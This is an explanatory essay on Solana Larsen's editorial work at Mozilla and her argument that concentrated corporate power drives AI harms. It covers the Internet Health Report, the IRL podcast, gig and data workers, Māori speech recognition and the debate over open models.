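# Solana Larsen on Power, Accountability and Trustworthy AI

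## Larsen's editorial work and Mozilla's trustworthy AI agenda

Solana Larsen is a Danish-Puerto Rican journalist and editor in Berlin. From 2016 to 2025 she worked at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, where she edited the Internet Health Report and led two seasons of the podcast IRL. In August 2026 she became managing editor of Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy. Her argument about artificial intelligence is mostly about power. She argues that AI harms people largely because a few companies decide how to build it. She favours making those companies answer for the results, opening their systems to scrutiny, giving workers and communities a say, and supporting alternatives. When the Mozilla Foundation (2023) released her second season of IRL, Larsen said it often felt as if people had lost control of the internet to "Big Tech, Big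 Data — and now Big AI".

She has made this case mainly as an editor, through other people's research and interviews, so readers need to distinguish her own views from those of her guests and Mozilla.

### From Global Voices to Mozilla

Hendrix (2026) writes in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press* that Larsen was one of the first editors at openDemocracy, a website about global politics, where she helped lead coverage of early disputes over copyright, open source software and electronic democracy. She then spent seven years as managing editor of Global Voices, a community of bloggers, writers and translators with sites in more than 30 languages. An earlier biography, CCCB Lab's *Solana Larsen*, says Global Voices was one of the first groups to draw attention to the arrest of bloggers around the world.

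Global Voices reversed the usual newsroom hierarchy. Filip Noubel, who later held Larsen's post as managing editor, said in an interview, Edgeryders' *Global Voices*, that the managing editor asked regional editors what was happening in their countries and what they wanted to write about that week, instead of commissioning stories. He was describing his own tenure, but Larsen's posts from 2014 fit the pattern. She discussed Taiwan's Sunflower protests with contributors in Taiwan, and Venezuela's protests with the Global Voices author Marianne Díaz. After a ferry sank off South Korea, she wrote about the foreign reporting that blamed the deaths on a national habit of obedience. In her later work on AI, she is similarly concerned with outsiders making decisions about people they have not consulted, though the outsiders are technology companies instead of the foreign press.

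Larsen calls herself a "journalist and activist" on her Global Voices author page, *Solana Larsen*. Between Global Voices and Mozilla, she also helped run a campaign for faster and cheaper internet access in 20 African countries. After Mozilla, she worked with the Open Knowledge Foundation, which promotes open data and open technology, on its AI Learning Labs and on publications about "The Tech We Want".

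### The Internet Health Report and IRL

Mozilla's *Internet Health Report* ran from a prototype in 2017 to an edition on AI in 2022. It compiled research, data and stories about the internet, and in its early years sorted them under five headings: decentralization, openness, privacy and security, web literacy, and digital inclusion. The first complete edition, in 2018, had around 50 articles in four languages, and Larsen's former colleagues at Global Voices translated them. When the Mozilla Foundation narrowed its programmes to AI, the report's focus narrowed to AI as well.

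On its page for the *2018 Internet Health Report*, the Mozilla Foundation called the report an "independent, open source compilation". Mozilla acknowledges its own role more openly in the mission statement on its wiki, which says the report "articulates Mozilla's voice and opinions", backed by research. Hundreds of outsiders contributed, but Mozilla's staff chose and framed the material. According to the mission statement, the report also tells stories of people and initiatives that can serve as "exemplary prototypes" for wider change. Stories chosen on that basis can prove that an alternative exists, but they are poor evidence of how often such alternatives succeed.

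IRL, short for "Online Life Is Real Life", is Mozilla's podcast. It started in 2017 and ran for five seasons under two hosts before returning in 2022 with Bridget Todd as host. Season 6 doubled as a special edition of the Internet Health Report and won a Webby Award in 2023. Season 7, which began in October 2023, had five episodes about people who build or regulate AI with the public in mind, including data workers, whom technology companies pay to label training data or moderate content.

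According to Mozilla's *About IRL* page, the Insights team, a small research and publishing group, led the editorial direction in those two seasons, and the company Pacific Content led the production. Larsen was the editor, Kasia Odrozek directed the team, and J. Bob Alotta was executive producer. Policy, advocacy, product and marketing staff all had input. Editorial direction on a show like this means choosing the themes, guests and angle of each episode. Those choices are the best evidence of Larsen's outlook that the podcast offers, since the guests give their own opinions and the narration is Todd's.

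The Mozilla Foundation made the four episodes of Season 8 with the public media company PRX, whose June 2025 announcement does not mention Larsen. By then, re:publica's conference biography, *Solana Larsen*, described her as Mozilla's lead editor "until recently".

### Trustworthy AI, 2020 to 2024

Both productions supported Mozilla's programme on what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that gives people agency and whose makers are accountable for the harm it does. The Mozilla Foundation turned to the subject in 2019. By the end of 2020 it had committed its whole movement-building budget, more than $20 million a year, to this work, and that December it published a white paper, "Creating Trustworthy AI". Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) lists Larsen among 21 collaborators but does not show which of the project's ideas came from her.

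The diagnosis starts with monopoly. Only a handful of technology giants, the Mozilla Foundation argued, had the resources to build AI. Six more problems follow:

- invasive collection of personal data
- bias and discrimination
- a lack of transparency that makes accountability harder
- an industry habit of shipping products before anyone questions the assumptions in them
- exploitation of workers and of the environment
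- attacks by bad actors

Mozilla listed these side by side. Larsen later ranked them, treating concentration of power (a few companies controlling the money, data, computing power and research agenda behind AI) as a cause of much of the rest.

Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* responds to this diagnosis with two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means designing AI from the outset around personal control, with privacy, transparency and well-being as key considerations. Accountability means that companies face consequences when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. The foundation expected agency to prevent some harm at the design stage and accountability to address the harm that still occurs. Transparency supports both principles, because people cannot contest a decision without knowing how a machine reached it. It means openness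 about how a system works, what its limits are and whose interests it serves.

Mark Surman, then the foundation's president and executive director, gave a shorter version to Matsakis (2023), in *Mozilla’s Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*. He described agency as being able to tell YouTube's recommendation system that you want less violent material. On accountability, he said that when a system makes a biased decision about a loan, a job interview or a government benefit, the people who deploy it should answer for the harm. His immediate worry was that too few players held too much power. Surman's wording puts the duty only on whoever deploys the system. If a bank refuses someone a loan using a credit-scoring model it bought, that wording leaves out the firm that trained the model. This debate needs a fuller sense of accountability, in which both builders and deployers must explain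 the system, answer for its harms and put them right.

Mozilla based its theory of how change happens on its own history. In the early 2000s, Microsoft dominated web browsing with Internet Explorer. Regulators restrained Microsoft, open source programmers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards, and users switched browsers. The foundation argued that all of this had to happen together, and it planned four areas of action for AI on the same model. In February 2024, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) reviewed these areas in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* and gave a mixed verdict.

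| Area of action | What Mozilla wanted in 2020 | What it found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry norms | Builders adopt good practice and involve a wider range of people in design | Big technology companies and the startups they fund dominate, though a movement for openness is growing |
| New products | Developers create tools with better privacy and transparency, and communities try out data trusts and co-operatives | Dozens of projects offer open models and auditing tools, but few people use them |
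| Consumer demand | The public chooses trustworthy products and puts pressure on companies | People pay more attention, but mainstream products give them little real choice |
| Regulation | Governments enforce existing laws, write new ones where necessary and gain the expertise to regulate | The EU and the United States have acted, but the technology and its harms move faster |

The update keeps agency and accountability in its definition and adds "individual and collective well-being". It describes the industry's problems more sharply than Mozilla did in 2020. Leading AI companies had stopped publishing their research and begun selling access to their models, while the largest technology firms had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly, in Mozilla's reading, to strengthen their own cloud businesses. Surman and colleagues had come to see open source and broad market access as key to agency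 and accountability, though they granted that open source alone would not solve AI's problems. The foundation lists Odrozek and Alotta, but not Larsen, among the update's collaborators, so its turn towards open source is Mozilla's position and can be attributed to Larsen only where she endorses it elsewhere.

### Owning and renting: Mozilla in 2026

Mozilla's language has since shifted further, from trust to ownership. Mozilla warns in *State of Mozilla 2025* that a few big companies are competing to control the "full stack" of AI hardware, software, data, energy and infrastructure. It calls this concentration "far more insidious" than Microsoft's former dominance of browsers, and hopes a "rebel alliance" of developers, activists, researchers and investors will break it.

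In January 2026, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, turned the warning into a strategy. In *Owners, not renters* (2026), he argues that people are starting to rent their intelligence from systems they cannot inspect, from landlords who can change the terms at any time. He concedes that closed systems are winning because they are easier to use. A developer gets model, hosting, safeguards and billing in one package, while the open equivalents are scattered across dozens of projects. He admits to using closed systems himself on late-night side projects. He thinks openness wins when it is the better deal, so Mozilla is building software that joins the open pieces together, along with a marketplace where communities can license their data on their own terms.

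He told Tech Policy Press in *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026) that the central question is now owning versus renting rather than open versus closed. An open model usually means one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the training data.

Mozilla's figures give this strategy some support. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones. In its developer survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla blames the tools for this gap. Developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure and computing (27%), while 17% said the models were not good enough. But operational trouble, not cost, distinguished the teams that had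 given up on open models from those that had stayed.

The same publication also reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This is awkward for Surman's (2026) claim, in *Mozilla President*, that with open source AI anyone can "look under the hood", and that this transparency can make AI safe and accountable by design. Outsiders can run and test most open models but cannot find out what went into them. Two months later, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman gave a more careful account, in which openness is a matter of degree and safety depends on the whole system around a model. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those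 eight. People who download a model no longer depend on a provider for access to it, but they still have no say in how the next one is made.

The comparison with Firefox has a weakness too. Programmers could write a browser on ordinary computers, whereas Krikorian himself calls computing power the "choke point" of AI. The 2020 white paper counted regulation as one of four necessary parts. Krikorian's five priorities for 2026 include work with governments that adopt open systems, but no new law. They also omit the people who label data, although the exploitation of these workers was on the original list of problems and they are central to Larsen's second season.

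Mozilla has pursued this strategy through two partnerships. In March 2026 it joined with Mila (2026), a research institute in Montréal, to work on open source AI, beginning with private memory for AI agents. In September it announced an agreement with the French company Mistral, whose models now help to power Smart Window, an AI assistant in Firefox. The service started in France and North America, with Britain and Germany due later in the year. Mozilla does not save conversations on its servers by default, and Mistral has agreed to retain no data. *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. He presented the deal as a defence against a handful of closed-model companies controlling browser, search engine and AI model together. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought the aim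 fair enough, but when he tried the assistant it got his first question wrong.

The agreement is a modest step by Krikorian's own standard. A promise to retain no data implies that Mistral receives the data, so people who use Smart Window are still renting AI, though they can choose the provider and get better terms.

### Google's payments

The standing objection to Mozilla as a critic of big technology companies is that most of its revenue comes from one of them, Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. According to Fortune (2024), these payments made up $510 million of the $593 million in revenue, or 86%, in Mozilla's 2021–2022 financial statement. Some of Mozilla's commercial income also reaches the foundation, where Larsen worked. In 2023 the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the corporation and other Mozilla entities, more than twice what it raised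 from donations and grants. The blogger Andrea Margiovanni calls Firefox an "antitrust insurance policy" for Google, which can point to it as proof that competition exists. The objection is about Mozilla's incentives, so it applies even if Google had no influence on the text of the Internet Health Report.

Mozilla answered in May 2025, when its chief financial officer testified in the US government's search monopoly case against Google. Mozilla said that its contracts do not make Google the exclusive search provider and that Firefox offers more than 50 others. It had replaced Google with Yahoo as the default between 2014 and 2017, but some users switched back to Google and others left Firefox altogether. Mozilla argued that without search revenue it might have to cut support for Gecko, the only remaining browser engine that competes with Google's and Apple's.

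That is a good defence of the choice of search engine, but making it means conceding the dependence. Critics can also cite it as a concrete case, because Mozilla was warning a court against a measure meant to weaken Google's monopoly. Mozilla's *Defending an open web* reports with approval that the judge, Amit Mehta, cited Mozilla's testimony when he rejected a ban on payments to small browsers. He may well have been right, since a ban could have left Google with one fewer rival.

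Surman accepts that Mozilla needs other income. In a statement that OSNews reproduces, he names advertising that respects privacy, online fundraising, and trustworthy open source AI, which he expects to keep Mozilla's products relevant. Open source AI is therefore both a cause and a business interest for Mozilla, so Mozilla's claims about the prospects of open models deserve the same scrutiny as any other company's claims about its market.

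## 2022: who has power over AI, and who answers for its harms

Larsen set out her own argument most fully in August 2022, two weeks after Mozilla published its Internet Health Report on AI. She and Bridget Todd, the host of IRL, were guests on Practical AI, a podcast for people who build AI systems. The episode, *AI IRL & Mozilla's Internet Health Report*, covers who decides how these systems work and who should answer for the harm they cause.

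### People make the decisions

Todd recalled that while they were working on scripts for IRL, Larsen objected to phrases such as "AI does this", because people program a system to do what it does. Todd had thought of technology as a "mystical robot", but came to believe that this picture benefited the people with power over AI by keeping them out of sight. Larsen likewise told the host, the data scientist Daniel Whitenack, that the mystique around AI serves those who use it to exert power.

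The rule fits machine learning badly if taken literally. Nobody programmed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to repeat racist and sexist stereotypes, and Mozilla attributes this behavior largely to its training data. But people chose the data and decided the model was good enough to release, which is enough for Larsen's argument. Some of these people have far more say than others. The first episode of the season featured Laura Nolan, who, according to Mozilla's *AI in Real Life* (2022), left Google after the company asked her to support a military surveillance project. Todd said that Nolan could not tell at first what her team's work was for, and found out by asking people in other departments.

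Larsen traced the decisions back to research. She had not expected a report about power to examine academic papers, and was surprised by how much journals influence the AI business. Research supplies the proofs of concept for what companies build. She argued that if big technology companies fund research and set the incentives, the result differs from what researchers would produce outside the elite American universities, or in another language. She told Ray Fernandez much the same in Fernandez (2022), *Top challenge to internet health is AI power disparity and harm*, and called for other sources of funding.

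Larsen said developers tend to design one solution for everybody, with a default user in mind who "often ends up looking a lot like the developer themselves". She and Todd also discussed Shmyla Khan of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, whose group advises big platforms after their systems have caused harm. About 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, yet Mozilla reports that other countries got only 13% of the hours Facebook spent labelling and deleting misinformation in 2020.

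The last step in Larsen's argument, as she told Fernandez, is that "if you are experiencing harm from a system, you know something about it" that its designer may not. She therefore wanted builders to give people a way to reach them, perhaps through a helpline or the system itself. This part of the argument is the hardest to dispute because it does not depend on the builder being a big company. A small public laboratory with excellent motives would still not know what its system does to a stranger in another country. But the people affected usually know the effect and not the cause. A courier can see that her pay has dropped, but not whether the company changed its formula or customers ordered less.

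### The research behind the report

Mozilla's *Internet Health Report 2022* (2022) combines a web page of facts about who has power over AI with five podcast episodes, featuring 20 contributors, about what could change. It warns of "powerful entities tightening their grip on AI". Other people did the research, but some of the wording represents Larsen's own view. Fernandez quotes her as saying that the harms of AI fall disproportionately on people "not advantaged by global systems of power", and the same sentence appears on the facts page.

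She presented the findings at Stanford University in January 2023. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Who has power over AI?* (2023), also raises the question of who should have more power in the future. Class Central's *Who Has Power Over AI?* lists the recording's chapter titles, which follow the report closely, from Amazon's dependence on AI to the values of AI researchers. Audience members asked about datasets, privacy and working with communities.

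Two claims on the facts page bear directly on Larsen's step from research to products. Mozilla's wording is loose in both cases.

According to Mozilla, 12 institutions produced more than half of the datasets that researchers used as benchmarks, or shared tests of performance, across more than 26,000 papers. The figure comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* by Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), who counted how often machine learning papers in a public catalogue, Papers With Code, used each dataset. The 12 institutions account for over half of the 43,140 uses, not half of the datasets. A few very popular datasets can account for that share even if hundreds of other institutions publish datasets that are rarely used. In most research areas, people were creating plenty of new datasets but used them less than the established ones.

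Koch and colleagues measured the trend with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. A score of 0 means researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. By 2020 the median score for a research task, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, was 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the score had risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

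Concentration grew more slowly in language research, where the median research community borrowed datasets from other tasks 27% of the time, compared with 72% in computer vision. This difference matters more in hindsight because language models became the centre of the industry soon after Mozilla's report came out. Not all of the 12 institutions are big technology companies. ImageNet, one of the most influential benchmarks, came from Stanford and Princeton.

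The second claim is that big technology companies fund nearly half of the most influential machine learning papers. The matching figure comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), which examines the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The share with an author employed by a big technology company rose from 13% in the first two years to 47% in the last two. That 47% refers to authors' employers, not to funding. When funding is also counted, 66% of the later papers had ties to such companies, so Mozilla could have made a stronger claim.

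Birhane and colleagues also annotated more than 3,500 sentences to see what the papers' authors valued. Performance came up in 96% of the papers. Only 15% connected the project to a social need, and just two papers mentioned possible negative effects, one only in passing. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative because it covers influential papers, which are the right ones for Larsen's purposes. Company authors appeared on 55% of its later papers, whereas an earlier automated count found them on 30% to 35% of all papers at the same conferences in 2019. Birhane's own affiliations included the Mozilla Foundation, which is relevant if an author's employer matters.

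Neither study traces a paper or a dataset into a product. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarks allow a few institutions to shape the field's agenda, but leave the evidence for this outside their paper's scope. Birhane and colleagues call the growing corporate presence "consistent with" the values they found. Another possible explanation for those values is that performance is easy to measure and compare. Koch and colleagues note that government funders first brought benchmarking into the field, after the downturn of the 1980s, because they wanted to know what their grants were buying. Larsen's account of how company money steers research is plausible, but these studies do not establish it.

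Some of the other figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Mozilla asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of those videos. This would count strongly against the algorithm if recommended videos made up only a third of everything the volunteers watched, but not if they made up 70%.

### Concentration since 2022

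The 2022 evidence was mostly about research. More recent figures show concentration in the production of models and in the computers that run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to universities. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. The research group Epoch AI chose the models using criteria such as performance and citations, so the list leaves out a lot of smaller work.

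Developers have also become less open. In 2020, about as many developers of notable models released their training code as withheld it. In 2025, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 models. According to a Fudan University commentary on the same report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

A few companies control computing power more firmly than any other part of AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and that the estimates count rented chips under the companies that own them. Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of use at 10% to 15% of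 the world total at the end of 2025, and the combined share of all the leading developers at probably under half.

A customer who leaves one AI developer for another may still be paying the same cloud company. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to profit from AI because developers need ever more computing, whichever one wins. Universities are in a much weaker position than they were when Koch and colleagues counted datasets. Stanford and Princeton could influence a whole field by assembling ImageNet, but very few universities can pay to train a leading model.

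### Who should answer

Whitenack asked who is accountable for AI, and to whom. Larsen first cited the familiar demand that big platforms explain how they moderate content and recommend posts. She then said that governments are accountable too, and she thought they were letting technology companies do things they would not tolerate from other employers.

She also asked for transparency about a system's limits and the interests it serves, not just a clear privacy policy. In her interview with Fernandez, she said users should be able to see what the code does, what data it collects, what decisions it makes and who benefits.

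Todd admitted that she orders from Amazon and Uber Eats while trying not to think about how they work, and suggested that many consumers do the same. Larsen replied that the burden should not fall on the user, which she said is why she talks so much about systems and regulation. She called for "joint responsibility", but each party can leave a shared duty to the others. Larsen did not say in the interview who should compensate a person harmed by an AI system, or who should have the power to order a correction. The second episode of IRL's season, on gig work, comes closer to an answer.

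### Couriers and their pay

Larsen used Ecuador as her example of a government looking the other way. She described a delivery worker in Quito, the head of a workers' association, who said the government was so scared of falling behind in AI that it would accept almost any terms from the platforms. The worker is evidently Yuly Ramírez, who appears in Mozilla's *When an Algorithm Is Your Boss* (2022).

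In the episode, Todd summarises Ramírez's view as being that fear of falling behind takes priority over human rights. Ramírez's own words, in translation, are that "they want to do everything digital, everything robotic", and she asks where human beings fit in. No official replies in the episode, so Larsen was retelling one side's view of the government's motives, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

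The workers' accounts of their conditions are better evidence. José Gonzalez, who had worked for one of the big apps for three years, said he never knew how much he would earn in a day and had no person to appeal to when the app cut his hours. Eduardo Meneses, who works for the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, described a rule that suspended workers for two days if they took more than 50 minutes. In a longer interview with Mozilla (2022), he said workers have to compete with one another to reserve their hours, which he considered the opposite of the flexibility platforms advertise. Ramírez, who had worked for Uber and Glovo, told the Solidarity Center, a labour rights organisation, that couriers once had base pay of $1 an hour and their rates then fell by almost half.

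Meneses was planning an app with a labour association and researchers in Quito. Workers would use it to record their distances and pay, and could then use the records to reconstruct how the platforms calculated their pay. A similar project in the United States had already produced results. In the summer of 2020, the delivery company Shipt replaced a pay formula that workers could understand with one they could not. Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at MIT, worked on a tool that let workers send in screenshots of their pay. The software inferred which formula Shipt had used and showed each worker how their pay had changed. It also pooled data from hundreds of workers across the country. According to Mozilla's episode, the new formula significantly cut pay for 41% of them.

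These workers were volunteers, and people who suspected a cut had more reason to take part, so the true share across Shipt's workforce may have been lower. Even so, the project addressed the weakness in Larsen's point about knowledge, which is that each worker knew only their own pay. By combining their records, workers could separate the effect of the formula from an ordinary bad week without needing Shipt's permission.

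Discovering a pay cut is not enough to reverse it. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute, said in the same episode that people pay a lot of attention to transparency and little to the measures that would make it effective, such as fines and a right to contest decisions. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had disappointed her, as she saw it as a law for putting products on the market. She had more hope for a separate proposal on platform work, under which a courier could demand the reasons for a decision and challenge it. In her account of accountability, which is fuller than the one Larsen gave Whitenack, the platform must explain its decisions and a public authority can punish it.

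### What concentration adds

Larsen's example from medicine fits poorly with the claim that concentrated power causes the harm. She said that the image databases used to diagnose skin diseases consist almost entirely of white skin, so the resulting systems do not work for other people. She named no company, and a hospital laboratory or three-person startup that trains a system on the same images will misdiagnose the same patients. Breaking up a large technology company would leave the smaller companies with the same bad data.

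Concentration could also repeat the same blind spots across products. If every developer relies on the same few datasets, comparing one system with a rival does little to reveal the blind spots they share. But this is concentration of datasets, and small developers add to it whenever they reuse a popular one to save money.

A better defence of Larsen is that after somebody discovers a fault, the concentration of power helps determine whether the people harmed can force a correction or go elsewhere. Larsen came close to saying this when she asked why there had to be "just that one big dataset" and why communities could not build their own systems. On this view, any developer might build a biased skin classifier by mistake, but power explains why it stays on the market after patients complain and why they have nothing better to use.

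Her own cases only partly support this. In dermatology, it was at least possible to act without waiting for a big company. Melalogic, a Black-owned business in Maryland, was collecting images of dark skin itself. Gig workers had a harder time. Mozilla reports that the driver-owned Drivers Cooperative in New York had signed up more than 6,500 drivers, while tens of millions of people worldwide depended on the big platforms. Calacci found it hard even to get workers to test his tools, because they were used to apps from companies with enormous design teams.

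Quito is a problem for the theory, however. By Larsen's own account, platforms had arrived there from many countries, so workers had several companies to choose from. If those companies all manage people in much the same way, a courier gains little by switching. The couriers lacked a right they could enforce against any platform, and more competition would not have given them one.

A dominant company can also be easier to correct. Fernandez reports that YouTube became more open about how its recommendations work after Mozilla's investigation with tens of thousands of volunteers. Campaigners could focus on one company instead of running separate campaigns against many small video sites, and any improvement reached everyone who used YouTube.

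Concentration therefore does little to explain why AI systems fail particular people, but it better explains why some of those failures last. It matters most where the alternatives depend on the same supplier, as when AI developers rent from the same cloud companies, or where a government is too keen on an industry to regulate it. A proper test of this idea would compare how long dominant companies and smaller competitors take to fix faults that users have reported. The studies of datasets and research papers in Mozilla's report were not designed to make that comparison.

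## 2023 to 2026: workers, communities and open alternatives

In 2022 Larsen asked why communities could not build their own AI systems. A year later she edited a season of IRL about people trying to do so. Mozilla quotes her as saying that the season's guests were "reclaiming power over AI to put people first". The five episodes came out between 10 October and 5 December 2023 and, according to Mozilla's episode list, covered open models, data workers, unproven AI in public life, speech recognition and the arts.

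Larsen found some of her material by asking for it on Mozilla's forum. In a post titled *Hi! Seeking stories for Mozilla's IRL Podcast*, she invited suggestions for "an inspiring story" about people developing a voice dataset, and for controversies. She told readers to assume the episode would mention Common Voice, Mozilla's own collection of recorded speech. A season put together this way will probably contain more successes than failures.

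In November 2023 she returned to Practical AI to discuss it. The show notes quote only the remark about Big AI. They don't include her opinion on whether developers should let anyone download a powerful model, the issue that most divided her guests.

### The dispute over open models

David Evan Harris argues for caution in Mozilla's *With AIs Wide Open* (2023). He had managed teams that kept harmful content off Facebook, then researched responsible AI at Meta until the company laid him off in 2022. He had long supported open source, but Llama 2, a language model that Meta encouraged others to use and adapt, made him reconsider. He feared that an intelligence agency could use it for a large disinformation campaign. But he describes such an agency as having great hardware, a big budget and well-trained engineers, so it is the kind of user best able to manage without Llama. Keeping the model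 closed would hinder a small group of propagandists more than it would hinder the agency.

Andriy Mulyar saw much the same danger but drew the opposite conclusion. His company, Nomic, launched GPT4All, which runs compressed language models on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. He said that somebody could pick 10,000 people, collect their Facebook profiles and have a chatbot pose as a human to sway each of them, at almost no cost. But he thought the technology was here to stay, and he was more afraid of a world in which a company like OpenAI "owns all the pipes for the information flow". He also cared about privacy, because OpenAI could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT. Some of the models available through GPT4All had not been trained to avoid offensive replies, and Nomic received complaints about offering them.

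Abeba Birhane, the cognitive scientist whose study of influential papers Mozilla had used in 2022, wanted AI to be open so that people could inspect it. She and her colleagues had audited training datasets and found child abuse, genocide and a great deal of pornography. When Meta presented Llama as open source, she went straight to the part of the paper about data and found "one tiny, small paragraph". She called for regulation to make companies disclose what data they use and where they got it. She accepted that bad actors could download a fully open model, and said people would have to keep working out how to balance openness against that risk.

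Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, saw openness as a spectrum and thought the right point on it depended on the model, the data and the use. She had joined the company during a project in which about 1,000 people from 60 countries built an open language model, BLOOM, because none of them could afford to train one alone. She compared reusing a model to buying second-hand clothes and altering them, which wastes less than starting from scratch. This is a good argument about the energy needed to train models, but a weaker one about the energy used to run them, because free models may encourage more use.

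These positions conflict less than the episode implies. Harris was worried about the weights and Birhane about the data, so a company could satisfy both by opening its training data to auditors while withholding the weights. Meta had done nearly the reverse. Harris's main disagreement is with Mulyar and Luccioni, because nobody can run a model privately or adapt it freely without the weights.

By late 2026 Mulyar and Luccioni had got much of what they wanted, since open models were widely used and close behind closed ones. Open models also have a commercial case, though Turing Post, introducing an interview with Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian, describes stories such as Pinterest saving $10 million by switching to them as real but often misunderstood. Birhane had got much less, because developers of open models still disclosed too little about their training data. Harris's proposal has also become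 harder to carry out, because if open models are only months behind, a company that withholds its weights mostly delays misuse rather than preventing it.

### The moderators' union in Nairobi

Making a model's weights downloadable does not help the people who label its data. On 1 May 2023, 150 content moderators met at a hotel in Nairobi and voted by a show of hands to register a union, the first of its kind according to Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*. Moderators screen violent and sexual posts for social media companies, which also use the moderators' decisions to train AI. Some of those at the meeting had labelled similar text so that ChatGPT would not produce it.

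Richard Mathenge had led a team doing this for Sama, an outsourcing company working for OpenAI. He said that after a week of training the material became so grotesque that he asked for psychiatric help for his team, but that Sama did too little. When the project ended, they were out of work and too traumatised to look for more. Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what it paid junior workers, who earned less than $2 an hour.

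The vote gave the moderators a union to speak through, but the episode reports no agreement with any employer. Subcontracting makes an agreement hard to get because Sama employs the workers, while its client decides what the work is and how much to spend on it. If the union wins better terms from Sama, the client can give the next contract to another company. Mathenge therefore wanted OpenAI to deal with workers directly.

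Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who had represented close to 200 data workers, got past the contractor in a different way, by taking companies such as Meta to court in Kenya. She wanted the government to regulate this work before anything else, because companies would always try to make more money at less cost. When critics told her she was driving away development, she answered that a company can both invest in Kenya and obey its laws.

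The union still exists, at least in name, now that the publicity has faded. Sundance Collab, a learning site for film-makers, lists Mathenge as administrator of the African Content Moderators Union and co-founder of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi non-profit. These titles don't show that moderators now have better pay or counselling.

Two other cases in the episode help explain what such a union needs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, customers can reject a large batch of work at once, which lowers a worker's approval rating. The campaign group Turkopticon collected a few thousand signatures against the practice and met with Amazon, bringing a woman whose rating had fallen too low for her to keep working. According to Krista Pawloski, one of the organisers, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them. The workers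 had no way to make Amazon act on their complaint.

Karya, a data company in India, did improve pay. Its co-founder Safiya Husain said it guaranteed about $5 an hour, around 20 times the local minimum wage, and still made a profit of 30% to 40%. If her figures are right, companies in this industry that pay little do so by choice. Karya also pays workers again when it resells their data, though by then only a couple of hundred of its more than 30,000 workers had benefited. These benefits depended on the company's founders, who could change their minds, so Mutemi's case for regulation applies to good employers as well.

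### Māori speech recognition

Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023) describes the best example of a community building its own system. Te Hiku Media, a Māori network with 21 local radio stations in New Zealand, had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Transcribing one hour of audio took at least three hours, so in the late 2010s its staff decided to train a computer to do it. They asked community groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, to read short sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech. They used Mozilla's open source software, Deep Speech, to train a speech recogniser, which they then adapted into an app that corrects learners' pronunciation.

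Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the data, not its owner. Its licence, named Kaitiakitanga after the Māori idea of guardianship, requires anyone who wants to reuse the data to ask permission, so the community can refuse a company or ask for something in return.

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a multilingual speech recogniser trained on audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours of te reo Māori. OpenAI kept the sources secret. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, said that some of his data scientists, who were not fluent speakers, found it "scarily good". A language expert found it useless. A buyer who does not speak the language could easily make the data scientists' mistake.

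Te Hiku then fine-tuned Whisper on its own recordings and got a better speech recogniser than its earlier one. A few hundred hours of careful recordings had added something that OpenAI's much larger collection lacked. Te Hiku could do this only because OpenAI had released Whisper openly. It gained control over its data and the finished tool, but the underlying model came from a company it regarded as a competitor. Mahelona expected OpenAI to catch up if it could get more Māori speech.

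The licence cannot prevent that on its own. It covers only the recordings Te Hiku holds, not those already on the web, and if a developer keeps its sources secret, Te Hiku may never learn that it has broken the terms. In practice, a licence like this one therefore depends on the disclosure rules Birhane wanted.

Halcyon Lawrence, a researcher from Trinidad and Tobago, questioned whether inclusion always helps people. She had once thought that voice assistants simply needed to learn more accents. Then, on a trip home, she remembered that people in the Caribbean had also used patois to keep colonial authorities from understanding them, and she began to wonder what power they would give up by sharing their voices. This complicates Larsen's 2022 complaint about datasets that leave people out, because some communities may prefer to stay out until they can set the terms.

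### From open data to data commons

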